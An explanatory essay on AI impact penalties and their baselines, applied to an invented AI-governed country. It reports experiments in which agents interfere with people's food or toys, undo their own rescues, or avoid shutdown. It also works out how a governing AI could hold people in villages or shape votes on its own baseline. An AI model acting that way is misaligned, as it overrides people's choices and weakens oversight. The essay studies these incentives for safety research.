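# Inaction, starting-state and stepwise baselines for measuring the impact of an AI that governs a society

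## What an impact measure is, and what changes when the AI governs

An impact measure is a rule that lowers an AI system's reward when the system changes the world more than its task requires. The amount subtracted from the reward is the impact penalty. Computing it requires a baseline, which is an actual or hypothetical state of the world to compare with the present one. The baseline could be the world as it was last year, or the world as it would be now if the AI had done nothing. AI safety researchers have discussed impact measures since about 2016 and have tried them mostly on simulated robots in very small worlds.

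For a robot alone in a room where nothing else moves, several of the usual baselines are the same. They differ once the world also changes for reasons other than the AI's actions, and the differences grow as the AI controls more of the world. The extreme case is a governing AI, which makes and carries out decisions for a whole society's institutions, such as its water works, payments and courts. The published experiments are far from that case, but their definitions are precise enough to reason from.

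### Why designers want a penalty at all

Nearly all of this work belongs to reinforcement learning. An agent (a program that acts, observes the result and acts again) receives a numerical reward after each step and learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. The designer writes the rule that determines the reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split that rule into a task part and an environment part. The task part is fairly easy to write, because the designer built the agent for that task and has thought about it. The environment part is harder, because it covers how the agent should treat everything else, which includes a great many things.

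*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under the fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise this. The designer can later add penalties for disturbing credit cards, keys and pets, but anything left out still carries no penalty, so an agent that maximises reward will ruin it if doing so improves its task performance even slightly.

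An impact penalty lets designers avoid listing everything the AI's reward should say about the environment. Lindner and colleagues draw on earlier work by Shah and others, which observed that the places where people live already suit them because people have spent a long time arranging them. If that's right, "leave things roughly as they are" can stand in for the environment part of the reward, though Lindner and colleagues call it a coarse substitute.

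A second argument doesn't need the world to be well arranged. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a game in rounds, in which the designers write a reward, the agent acts on it, and the designers see what went wrong and write a better one. Mistakes are tolerable as long as the next round can still go well. A factory robot that drives to the wrong place wastes a few minutes, but if it breaks an expensive machine, no later instruction will bring the machine back. On this view, the penalty protects the designers' chance to correct their mistakes.

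*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses two examples to explain why irreversible change should be penalized rather than prohibited. In one, the agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, so a rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it. A penalty lets the agent weigh the damage against the task.

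### The general form

Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) \;-\; \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s'$ is the baseline state. The deviation measure $d$ quantifies the difference between the present state and the baseline, and the scale factor $\beta$ ($\lambda$ in other papers) sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of deviation. Lindner and colleagues use nearly the same formula and note that it covers most proposals in the literature.

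Suppose the robot loses 2 points of reward by walking round the vase and gains 50 by making an omelette, and breaking either the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 5. With $\beta$ at 1, the penalty for breaking either is 5 points, so the robot walks round the vase but breaks the eggs. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is only half a point, so the robot breaks the vase rather than walk round it. With $\beta$ at 20, the penalty is 100 points, so the robot doesn't make the omelette.

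So the formula produces sensible behaviour only within some range of the scale factor, and the designer doesn't know that range in advance. The usual procedure is to start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues point out that this can fail if the useful range is narrow, because a single step down may skip it and turn an idle agent into an unsafe one. Trial and error also assumes that errors are tolerable, which is reasonable for a simulated robot.

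### Three baselines

The definitions need an action that lets the AI do nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues assume that this action, called a no-op, is always available and has the same effect as turning the AI off for that step.

The starting-state baseline, $s_0$, is the world as it was when the AI took charge. It's the obvious candidate, and somebody can record it that day. But the world changes even when the AI does nothing. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the penalty rises as the hands of a clock turn, though the agent never touched them. An AI with this baseline can lower its penalty by stopping changes that people cause, which researchers call interference.

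The inaction baseline, $s_t^{(0)}$, is the world as it would be now if the AI had taken the no-op at every step since it took charge. Clock hands turn in that world too, so the measure doesn't penalize their movement. But the AI's successes count as deviations from the baseline for as long as they last, which can give the AI a reason to undo them once it has collected the reward, a behavior called offsetting.

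The stepwise baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing at its latest step but had otherwise acted exactly as it did. Turner and colleagues introduced it to remove the motive for offsetting. Under this baseline, each action counts once, when the AI takes it, and the penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

The number in brackets marks the moment at which the imagined AI stops acting. For a warehouse robot at step 100, the starting-state baseline is the warehouse before the robot's first move. The inaction baseline is the warehouse after a hundred steps with the robot idle, and the stepwise baseline is the warehouse after ninety-nine real steps and one idle one. The last two are hypothetical, so someone has to predict them. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator in their experiments, which they could do because they had built the world themselves.

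On its own, the stepwise baseline can miss delayed damage. Suppose the robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will carry it over an edge two steps later. Right after the action the vase is whole, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the vase on the belt, so the penalty misses the damage. To catch it, the AI looks ahead and compares the futures that would follow from the actual state and from the baseline state if it did nothing from then on. The papers call this an inaction rollout. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later moment. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later moments, giving less weight to distant ones, so damage that arrives after any fixed date still adds to the penalty.

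The never-activated baseline, an older idea, is the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on and people knew it. Lindner and colleagues note in passing that this differs from a world with an idle AI, since a machine's mere presence can influence what happens around it.

These baselines are reference points for measuring impact, not goals. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes this use, found in research on side effects, from the use of a similar "do nothing" reference elsewhere in machine learning to judge how well a system performs. A designer can choose the inaction baseline without thinking that the world would be good if the AI did nothing. But the penalty still pushes the AI toward that world, whether or not it is good, and only the task reward pushes the other way.

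### Turning a difference into a number

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show that this is inadequate because the measure reaches its maximum once the agent has done anything irreversible and can no longer get back. A hundred broken vases then receive the same penalty as one, so an agent that has broken one vase has no further reason to be careful.

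Their replacement, relative reachability, counts how many states of the world have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. It needs a definition of "reach" first:

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;\,y)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$ when it follows the plan $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a number no greater than 1. With $\gamma_r$ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. With $\gamma_r$ at exactly 1, distance drops out, and what remains is the chance of ever getting there. Relative reachability is then

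$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\bigr)$$

For every possible state $s$, the agent calculates how much less reachable $s$ is from the current state than from the baseline, counting any gain as zero. The deviation is the average of these losses over all states. In a deterministic world of a thousand states, if reachability ignores how many steps it takes to reach a state, an action that makes thirty states permanently unreachable has a deviation of 0.03.

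In one of the test worlds, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it down is quicker but wedges it in a corner, so states with the box anywhere else can no longer be reached. Pushing it sideways takes slightly longer but keeps most of those states reachable. Neither push is fully reversible, so the simple measure scores them the same and the agent pushes the box down. With relative reachability, the agent pushes it sideways.

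Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner and colleagues give the agent, besides its real task, a set of auxiliary goals, and penalise any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \bigr|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards worth slightly less. The symbol $\varnothing$ is the no-op, so the stepwise baseline is built into the formula. Since the size of the $Q$ values is arbitrary, the method first divides the penalty by a scaling term, $C(s)$, which adds up what the agent could expect on all the auxiliary goals if it did nothing for one step. With $P$ for the penalty and $r$ for the task reward as before, the agent receives

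$$r(s,a) \;-\; \lambda \cdot \frac{P(s,a)}{C(s)}, \qquad C(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

In most of the test worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can pursue nothing. Every $Q_i$ drops to zero, so the penalty before scaling equals the scaling term. Dividing one by the other gives 1, so finishing the job is worth $1 - \lambda$, and the agent never finishes if $\lambda$ is above 1. Turner and colleagues interpret $\lambda$, "loosely speaking", as the designer's estimate of how wrong the reward might be.

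Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary goals at random, without trying to make them resemble anything a person would want. Surprisingly, five such goals were enough to make the agent go round a crate that an ordinary agent shoved into a corner. Their explanation is that being able to do one thing tends to go with being able to do others, so an agent that keeps its options open for arbitrary goals usually keeps them open for the right one. This is some evidence that random goals work in worlds of a few dozen squares. The result may carry over to larger worlds, though an auxiliary goal drawn at random for an entire country would be hard even to describe.

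If AUP has one auxiliary goal for each state, with a reward for reaching that state, it is essentially the same as relative reachability under certain conditions. Both measure which states are accessible, or what the AI itself could still do. This focus matters when people other than the designer have to live with the AI. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that an assistant can steadily reduce the influence of a bystander's own actions while every state stays accessible through somebody else. A reachability measure would not detect this.

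A further choice, which applies to both, is whether to count gains as well as losses. Relative reachability as Krakovna and colleagues first defined it is decrease-only, meaning it counts only losses. AUP uses the absolute difference, so it penalizes a gain in ability as much as an equal loss. Turner and colleagues defend penalizing gains, odd as that seems, with the case of an AI that expects its operators to shut it down. By avoiding the shutdown, the AI becomes better able to pursue every goal it has, compared with doing nothing, and a decrease-only measure wouldn't penalize that. Krakovna and colleagues concede the point but note that absolute counting hinders desirable change more than decrease-only counting does. Their formula and all three baselines work with either version.

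*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) takes the basic design beyond toy worlds by applying an AUP-style penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the $Q$ values with scores from a group of overseers, but still compares the agent's action with a conservative default action, which may be "do nothing".

### What keeps the world fit for people

In one sentence of *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline goes with a different assumption about how the world comes to suit the true goal of the AI's designers. Turner's thesis repeats the sentence three years later. The idea deserves more development than either text gives it.

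Comparing with the starting state assumes that the initial state was what mattered, as when people have put the furniture where they want it and the AI should leave it there. Comparing with inaction assumes that the processes under way when the AI arrived, such as dinner being brought to the table, would have produced something people want if left alone. Using the stepwise baseline means trusting processes that keep responding to what the AI does. For example, a robot leaves a crate in a corridor and a worker moves it, which restores order in a way nobody planned at the outset. Turner and colleagues say they meant this baseline to allow for the responses of others in the environment, including humans.

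In each case, something outside the AI keeps the world in order. This is true by design in the test worlds, where the agent is one small square among belts, boxes and people that follow their own rules. It's also roughly true of a cleaning robot. For a governing AI, it gradually stops being true as more institutions come under the AI's control. The papers don't discuss this, so what follows is an inference from their definitions that no experiment has tested.

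The inaction baseline assumes that the processes under way on the AI's first day would have continued. Those processes were human offices, with their staff, habits and backlogs. Ten years later, using the baseline requires an account of what those offices would have done if they had kept running. Nobody observed this, and the people best able to guess have retired or forgotten. The baseline is still well defined, but it is now closer to speculation than to a prediction someone could check, and the AI has the most data for constructing it.

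The starting-state baseline doesn't have that problem, because the record of the first day stays the same. But an AI that governs a country, issuing its building permits and paying its pensions, has much better tools than a household robot for keeping things as they were on that day.

The problem with the stepwise baseline is the no-op. The assumption was that other processes respond to what the AI does. But if the AI dispatches the repair crews, sends the flood warnings and hears the appeals, it does most of the responding itself, so when it does nothing for one step, the repairs, warnings and appeals stop too. The penalty would then compare the results of the AI's actions with a country whose government has stopped working. Almost any action would look different from that, and it would look harmless under a decrease-only measure.

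How badly each assumption fails depends on who runs the process at the time of the comparison. All three mostly hold for an AI that drafts letters for an office full of clerks.

### How much AI decides in 2026

No government has given AI as large a role as this argument assumes. The most ambitious plan comes from the United Arab Emirates, whose Cabinet approved a national strategy for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in late November 2026. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan) reports that the government wants to use such systems to transform half of its sectors, services and processes within two years. This is only a target, and "transform" could mean many things.

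Elsewhere, AI is used more narrowly. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that US states including Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that analyses food-assistance cases and flags possible problems. A flag isn't a decision, but a family whose benefits stop during the review may notice little difference.

Whether anybody looks into it depends partly on staffing. Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" there because the department no longer has the people. He would give AI agents minimal privileges and have them report back. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep the humans (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If an AI takes over a task because the staff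 has gone, nobody is left to do the task when the AI stops.

### The lowland country

The calculations use an invented example, the lowland country, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. An AI governs the country for twenty years. The people have ten options in year 0, and at any later time each option is either available or lost.

| Option | Number | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The fishing villages | 1 | The coast, which the AI runs from year 0 |
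| The harbour town | 1 | The coast, which the AI runs from year 0 |
| The river farmland | 1 | The rivers, which the AI runs from year 0 |
| Lowland districts kept dry by pumps | 4 | The pumps, which human engineers run through year 10 and the AI runs afterwards |
| The ability to run public services without the AI | 1 | People who still know how |
| Upland districts | 2 | Neither the coast nor the pumps |

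The ten options have equal weight, and the AI loses 0.1 of reward a year for each one that differs from the baseline. The scale factor is 1, and there is no discounting, so year 19 counts as much as year 1. If the country has lost the harbour town and the river farmland while the baseline still has both, the penalty is 0.2 for that year and 1.6 over eight such years. The largest possible penalty in a year is 1, when the country differs from the baseline on all ten options. If the country has kept an option that the baseline has lost, absolute counting also adds 0.1 to the penalty, while decrease-only counting adds nothing.

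This is a small version of relative reachability. Each option is either available or lost, like a state whose reachability is 1 or 0. The ten options stand in for every possible state, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest when they acknowledge that their exact measure is unworkable outside toy worlds and propose using a set of representative states. They also propose weighting the states, since people care about some far more than others. Equal weights would certainly be wrong for a real country, where a harbour town and a few fishing villages would hardly count the same. The example deliberately counts options open to the country's people, whereas the published measures count what the AI itself can reach or achieve.

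The pumps affect the calculation most, because four of the ten options depend on them, and those four are together worth 0.4 a year. Pumping is also the only process that passes from the engineers to the AI. If the AI stops work in year 5, nobody tends the coast or the rivers, but the engineers keep pumping. If it stops in year 12, nobody runs the pumps either.

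## The sushi belt: comparing with the day the AI took over

Krakovna and colleagues built a tiny simulated restaurant called Sushi to see how an agent with a starting-state baseline behaves when people are also changing the world. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person will eat the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can go left and then down, which leaves the dish alone, or it can step into the dish's square on the way and knock the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps, and the agent loses no points for taking steps, so the task reward gives it no reason to touch the person's food.

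### A dish, a pallet and a toy train

The agents learned by trial and error. Krakovna and colleagues trained each version for 10,000 episodes with 20 different random seeds, and scaled the average result so that 1 is the best behaviour and 0 means that the agent takes the dish away. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it usually happened to leave the dish alone. With a penalty, the outcome depended on the baseline and the deviation measure:

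| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability (how hard it is to get back to the baseline) | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
| Relative reachability | Takes the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
| Attainable utility (the measure used in AUP) | Takes the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |

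Both failures scored 0. At the start, the agent can reach many states that contain the dish. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can't reach any of those states, but if the agent takes the dish off the belt, it still exists. Taking it away therefore keeps the world closer to its starting state. Counting gains as well as losses made little difference. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight scale factors from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best, but tuning didn't help, because even a small penalty can decide between two routes that are equally good for the task.

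Plain unreachability passes only because the agent can't restore the starting state whether or not it interferes, so it gets the maximum penalty either way. DeepMind's summary, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, says this avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason". In a real country, something irreversible happens within minutes of any takeover. From then on the penalty would be at its maximum whatever the AI did, so it would no longer restrain the AI.

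Turner and colleagues ran a similar test with a pallet that slides towards a person. The agent can stop the pallet by touching it. They compared seven agents, including one with no penalty, and only the AUP variant with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet. The standard AUP agent, which differed from that variant only in its baseline, let the pallet through, so this is clearer evidence of the baseline's effect than the Sushi result.

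*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives a third case, in which a toy train runs on a track and breaks if the agent steps on it. One agent was penalised for any change from the features of the starting state. It stepped on the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is.

All these results date from 2018 to 2020 and come from very small grids. Agents have become far more capable since, but that is no reason to expect the problem to go away, because these agents found the behaviour that scored best under the penalty, and a more capable agent would find more ways to do the same.

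### A definition of interference

In the first Sushi world, the agent could interfere without going out of its way. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) changed the layout so that the agent had to take a longer path to reach the dish. It also replaced the penalty with a bonus for still being able to carry out possible future tasks, each of which is to bring about a randomly chosen state. With this bonus and no baseline, the agent made the detour and removed the dish in every episode. It never removed the dish when the bonus left out tasks that would have become impossible anyway had the agent done nothing. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode with no baseline and 0.05 times when those tasks were left out.

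A starting-state penalty resembles the bonus that uses no baseline. Its reference point is fixed, so the agent can lower the penalty only by affecting what is still possible now.

The 2020 paper defines interference by taking the task away. Set the task reward to zero everywhere, so that the agent collects only the auxiliary reward $r_{\text{aux}}$, which is the bonus (or a penalty, with a minus sign). The value of following a plan $\pi$ from the starting state is then

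$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Let $\pi'$ be the default course of action, such as doing nothing. An interference incentive exists if there is some other plan $\pi_{\text{int}}$ for which

$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

In other words, an agent with no job to do would still come out ahead by acting rather than leaving things alone.

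The paper's example has two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$. By default the world moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and can't go back, but the agent can hold it in $x_0$. Let $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ be the chances that the future task requires $x_0$ or $x_1$, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the bonus. Subtracting the value of the default from the value of holding gives

$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(x_0) - W_{\pi'}(x_0) = \gamma\beta\,\bigl[F(0) - (1-\gamma)\,F(1)\bigr]$$

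The agent gains by keeping the world in $x_0$ whenever $F(0)$ is greater than $(1-\gamma)F(1)$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a chance of about 1 in 100 that somebody will want the old state is enough, because the agent can still move from $x_0$ to $x_1$ one step late but can never move back. So an agent that values open options will nearly always prefer to stop an irreversible change, even one that almost everybody wants.

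### The fishing villages

None of these experiments involves a society, so applying their results to one relies on inference from the definitions. In the lowland country, the residents of the fishing villages leave by choice. Young people find work elsewhere, the school closes, and the last families sell their boats. After year 5, living as a villager there is no longer an option for anyone.

The starting-state baseline still contains the villages, so the AI loses 0.1 a year from year 6 to year 20, for a total of 1.5.

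To apply the definition, we need a default, so suppose that by default the AI runs the country as usual and lets people live where they like. The default can't be literally doing nothing, because the AI would then also stop tending the coast and the rivers. With the task reward set to zero and everything else equal, the default plan is worth −1.5 and a plan that keeps the villages inhabited is worth 0, so there is an interference incentive of 1.5.

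With the task reward restored, the AI gains from any method of keeping people in the villages that reduces its task reward by less than 1.5 over the twenty years. A programme that reduced it by 0.05 a year would take away 1.0 in total and leave the AI 0.5 ahead. The AI could do this without force. If it issues building permits, it could be slow to approve housing in the towns, and if it makes payments, it could subsidise boats. Some of this might be good policy if the villagers had asked for it, but the AI would have the same incentive even if they all wanted to leave.

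Partial success also lowers the AI's penalty, by 0.1 for each year of delay. If the AI could resettle the villages in time for year 11, it would lower the penalty by 1.0. But once the villages are beyond recovery, the penalty is the same whatever the AI does, so it no longer affects the AI's choices. The AI therefore has the most incentive to interfere while people are still deciding whether to leave.

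Lowering the scale factor from 1 to 0.1 cuts the gain from stopping the moves to 0.15. It also cuts the penalty for a village that the AI ruins through carelessness, because the two penalties are the same. The formula compares two states of the country, regardless of who caused the difference.

### Reforms, new generations and new beliefs

Most social change has the same structure as the emptying of the villages. For example, if a country's laws let only certain families own farmland, a reform that opens ownership to everyone gives most people a new option and takes a privilege from a few. Absolute counting penalises both changes. Decrease-only counting penalises only the loss, so it still counts against this reform, but it penalises reforms that take nothing from anyone less than absolute counting does.

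Generational change often happens without anyone deciding on it. A trade or a dialect disappears because the people who know it die and their grandchildren don't take it up. An AI that runs the schools could slow this down considerably, and a starting-state penalty would give it an incentive to do so.

Beliefs are harder to treat as options, but there is some theory about an AI that holds on to people's earlier beliefs. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider an AI that judges everything by what a person wanted at the outset. If the person begins as a conspiracy theorist, the AI's best plan is to keep supplying conspiracy theories, even if the person would otherwise have outgrown them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

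Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Circumstances change steadily, and people's values follow at a learning rate $w$. Each assistant keeps a record of its user's past values, updates it at a rate $u$, and pulls the user towards it with strength $\alpha$. For a single user, the number of steps by which the user's values trail behind circumstances settles at

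$$\frac{\alpha + u}{u\,w}$$

With $w$ at 0.05, as in their simulations, the values of a person without an assistant lag 20 steps behind circumstances. With an assistant, and with $\alpha$ and $u$ both at 0.1, the lag is 40 steps, and it rises to 220 if the assistant updates its record ten times more slowly. A record that never changes is the counterpart of a starting-state baseline. With such a record, the same equations imply that the person's values move at a third of the speed of circumstances, so the gap grows forever.

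This result comes from an assumed model in which assistants influence people through conversation rather than through control of institutions. Tomašev and colleagues also don't claim that values which fit the times are morally better. The model does show that the stale record causes the delay even without bad intentions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that the loss can be moral. People can't list in advance everything they will later recognise as important, so fixing values in the systems that dominate government excludes whatever they recognise afterwards. Its example is a system designed in 2026 with too little regard for digital minds, which by 2050 is too entrenched to modify.

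### The case for a recorded date

The starting-state baseline has the advantage of being recorded rather than predicted, so an auditor can check the AI's figures against it twenty years later. A measure such as relative reachability still requires an estimate of what is possible from the present state, but the AI can't lower its penalty by distorting its estimate of what would have happened without it.

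This baseline also doesn't reward the AI for undoing a rescue. In an experiment where the agent saves a vase from breaking, every penalty with the starting-state baseline worked well, because the vase was whole at the start. This advantage applies only to work that preserves things. If the AI builds a hospital where there was none, the country differs from its starting state for as long as the hospital stands. Under absolute counting, the AI then has a motive to pull the hospital down after collecting the reward for building it.

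The argument with most behind it concerns what the starting state reveals. Shah and colleagues, whose work lies behind the idea that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, give the example of a robot in a room with a vase in the middle. Alice has been walking about the room for some time and the vase is intact. Since relatively few ways of crossing the room avoid the vase, Alice probably cares about it. Their algorithm takes each possible set of preferences $\theta$, adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the observed state $s_0$, and picks the $\theta$ that makes this total largest:

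$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past},\, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

The method avoided the vase. It also left the toy train running, although Krakovna and colleagues had expected it to interfere in changing worlds because it too relies on the starting state. In another test, the robot had no task reward, and it inferred from two apples in a basket that it should pick more. Lindner, Shah and colleagues later extended the idea beyond grids in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), recovering a simulated robot's skill from a single state.

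This is good evidence that the starting state contains information about what people want, but much weaker evidence for using that state as a baseline. The robot that picked apples had learned from the starting state that it should change something, while in the same tests the agent penalised for departing from that state broke the train.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) allows a rough estimate of the value missed by a baseline fixed on the day the AI took over. The paper agrees that past human activity makes the present state informative, and adds that continued activity tends to improve that state further. In its illustrative grid world with no AI, the total value is about 7.8, of which roughly 4.1 comes from the state people have already reached and 3.7 from improvements they go on to make. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy acknowledge that the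 parameters are arbitrary, and they can construct cases in which human activity makes things worse. Still, anyone who trusts the starting state because people shaped it has a reason to let them keep shaping it.

### Whose arrangements the date protects

Shah and colleagues' model has only one person, Alice, whereas a country has millions of people with unequal power. The country's state reflects mainly what the powerful wanted, along with a good deal of luck. The longer the algorithm assumes Alice has been in the room, the more strongly it treats the intact vase as evidence that she cares about it. By the same reasoning, a law that had kept some families from owning land for two centuries would look like something people wanted very much. The data would show little sign of the families who had objected all along, because they never had the power to change the law.

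*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, describes how such arrangements sustain themselves. Where institutions reward favouritism, it is sensible to favour one's own group. People come to regard this as right, and their attitudes help keep the institutions in place. The paper's concern is that AI that follows present preferences reinforces these attitudes. A governing AI with a starting-state baseline would also preserve the institutions themselves. The baseline would not distinguish a cherished custom from an injustice, since departing from either raises the penalty.

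The handover date is also arbitrary. It might fall during a drought, or a week before a new law takes effect. If the AI had taken charge of the lowland country after year 5, the baseline would contain no fishing villages. Their absence would then carry no penalty, and under absolute counting a revival would carry a penalty of 0.1 a year, even though nothing about the villages or the people who left them would be different. Whoever chooses the date would also be choosing what the AI protects, so every interest group would have a reason to fight over it.

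### Resetting the date by vote

An obvious remedy is to let people move the date. The papers on baselines don't discuss this, so what follows is inference. Suppose the lowland country votes at the end of year 10 to make that day the new starting state. The penalty for the empty villages then stops, and the total falls from 1.5 to 0.5. If the country resets the date at the end of every year, the penalty is 0.1. Similarly, in Tomašev and colleagues' model, the lag shrinks as assistants update their records faster.

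But a reset also ends the penalty for damage the AI itself caused. If the AI lets a lowland district flood after year 5, the penalty is also 1.5 under the fixed date, but a reset at the end of year 10 cuts it to 0.5, and yearly resets cut it to 0.1. Frequent resets therefore reduce the AI's motive to interfere and its motive to be careful by the same amount.

Voting on each item separately would do better. The voters could strike the villages from the baseline and keep the flooded district in it, because they can ask who caused each loss and whether anyone minded. This replaces an accidental date with a chosen one and adds the judgement missing from the formula, but the protection then depends on how well people vote.

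The AI has a stake in the vote, because it saves 1.0 over the remaining ten years if people write off the flooded district at the end of year 10. It may also control much of what they know about why the district flooded. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, given basic demographic information, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, and that model is now several generations old. Between votes, the AI still gains by keeping things as they are, so some of the people voting on the villages' future would be living there only because the AI had made it hard to leave.

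Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. Each either permitted undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious to be very useful. A vote gives priority to present preferences, which is defensible, though the AI will have helped to shape them. It also counts only the preferences of people who can vote. If the injustice on the first day was that some people couldn't, they have no say in the reset, and under absolute counting, giving them the vote would itself raise the penalty.

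## The rescued vase: comparing with a world where the AI did nothing from the start

Under the inaction baseline, the AI no longer gains by keeping people in the fishing villages. The villagers would have left even if the AI had been idle since its first day, so the empty villages don't count as a deviation from the baseline. But an idle AI wouldn't have rescued anyone, so the AI may gain by undoing the effects of its own rescues.

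### A vase on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues show the effect in a small world called Vase. A conveyor belt carries a vase to an edge, where it falls and breaks. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The episode lasts 20 steps, moving loses no points and there are no other rewards, so the agent should take the vase off and stay put. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 on this task. With the inaction baseline and most deviation measures, the agent takes the vase off, collects its 50 points and puts the vase back on the belt, so it breaks.

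In the baseline, nobody touched the vase, so it broke. An intact vase counts as a deviation, so the agent loses a little reward at every step while the vase stays whole. If the agent puts the vase back and lets it break, the losses stop and the agent keeps the 50 points.

With the stepwise baseline, as with the starting-state one, the vase stayed off the belt whatever the deviation measure. With the inaction baseline, the result depended on whether the measure counted gains as well as losses, and on whether it took account of distance:

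| Deviation measure, with the inaction baseline | Distance counts | Distance ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Puts the vase back | Leaves it off |
| Relative reachability, decrease-only | Puts the vase back | Leaves it off |
| Relative reachability, absolute | Puts the vase back | Puts the vase back |
| Attainable utility, decrease-only | Sometimes puts it back | Not run |
| Attainable utility, absolute | Puts the vase back | Not run |

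Krakovna and colleagues suspect that the "sometimes" result occurred because learning hadn't settled, so it is weak evidence in that measure's favor. As in Sushi, tuning the scale factor didn't fix the failures.

Decrease-only relative reachability passes when it ignores distance, because it then counts only states that the agent could have reached from the baseline and now can't reach at all. An agent with an intact vase can still reach every state with a broken one by putting the vase back, so there is no penalty to remove. When distance counts, the broken-vase states are slightly further away than they are from the baseline, where the vase is already broken. If breaking it would take four steps, the reachability of the baseline state is about 0.96 instead of 1. The resulting penalty is tiny, but the agent can remove it without giving anything up. Absolute counting penalises the rescue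 itself, because the agent can now reach states with an intact vase that it couldn't reach from the baseline.

Turner and colleagues ran a version called Offset, in which the agent earns 1 for moving down twice, which pushes the vase clear of a wall where it would disappear. If the agent then put the vase back, they took 2 off a performance score that the agent couldn't see. Of their seven agents, only the two with the inaction baseline failed. One was a variant of AUP, and the other used relative reachability with distance counted. Both planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, so neither bad luck in learning nor poor prediction explains the result. The standard AUP agent, which differed from the AUP variant only in its baseline, passed.

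One version of the inaction baseline doesn't penalize rescues, and it did as well as any combination across Krakovna and colleagues' main tests. But a measure that leaves out distance also leaves out any damage the AI could repair, however long the repair would take. An AI could close a hospital for nine years without penalty, as long as it could reopen it. Decrease-only counting also fails to discourage an AI from avoiding shutdown.

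The definition creates a further problem that the papers don't raise. The rescue counts as no loss only because the agent could still break the vase. If the agent made the vase unbreakable, every state with a broken vase would become unreachable, and the measure would count those states as losses. Similarly, a government that eradicated a disease would make every state with that disease unreachable, while one that treated patients year after year would not. With equal weight on every state, the measure would favour treatment over eradication. To prevent this, someone has to choose the weights or a list of options that people want.

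### The harbour town

The lowland country has such a list, but it doesn't include "a drowned harbour town", so under decrease-only counting the AI receives no penalty for saving the town. The rest of the example uses absolute counting, which designers might prefer because of the shutdown problem.

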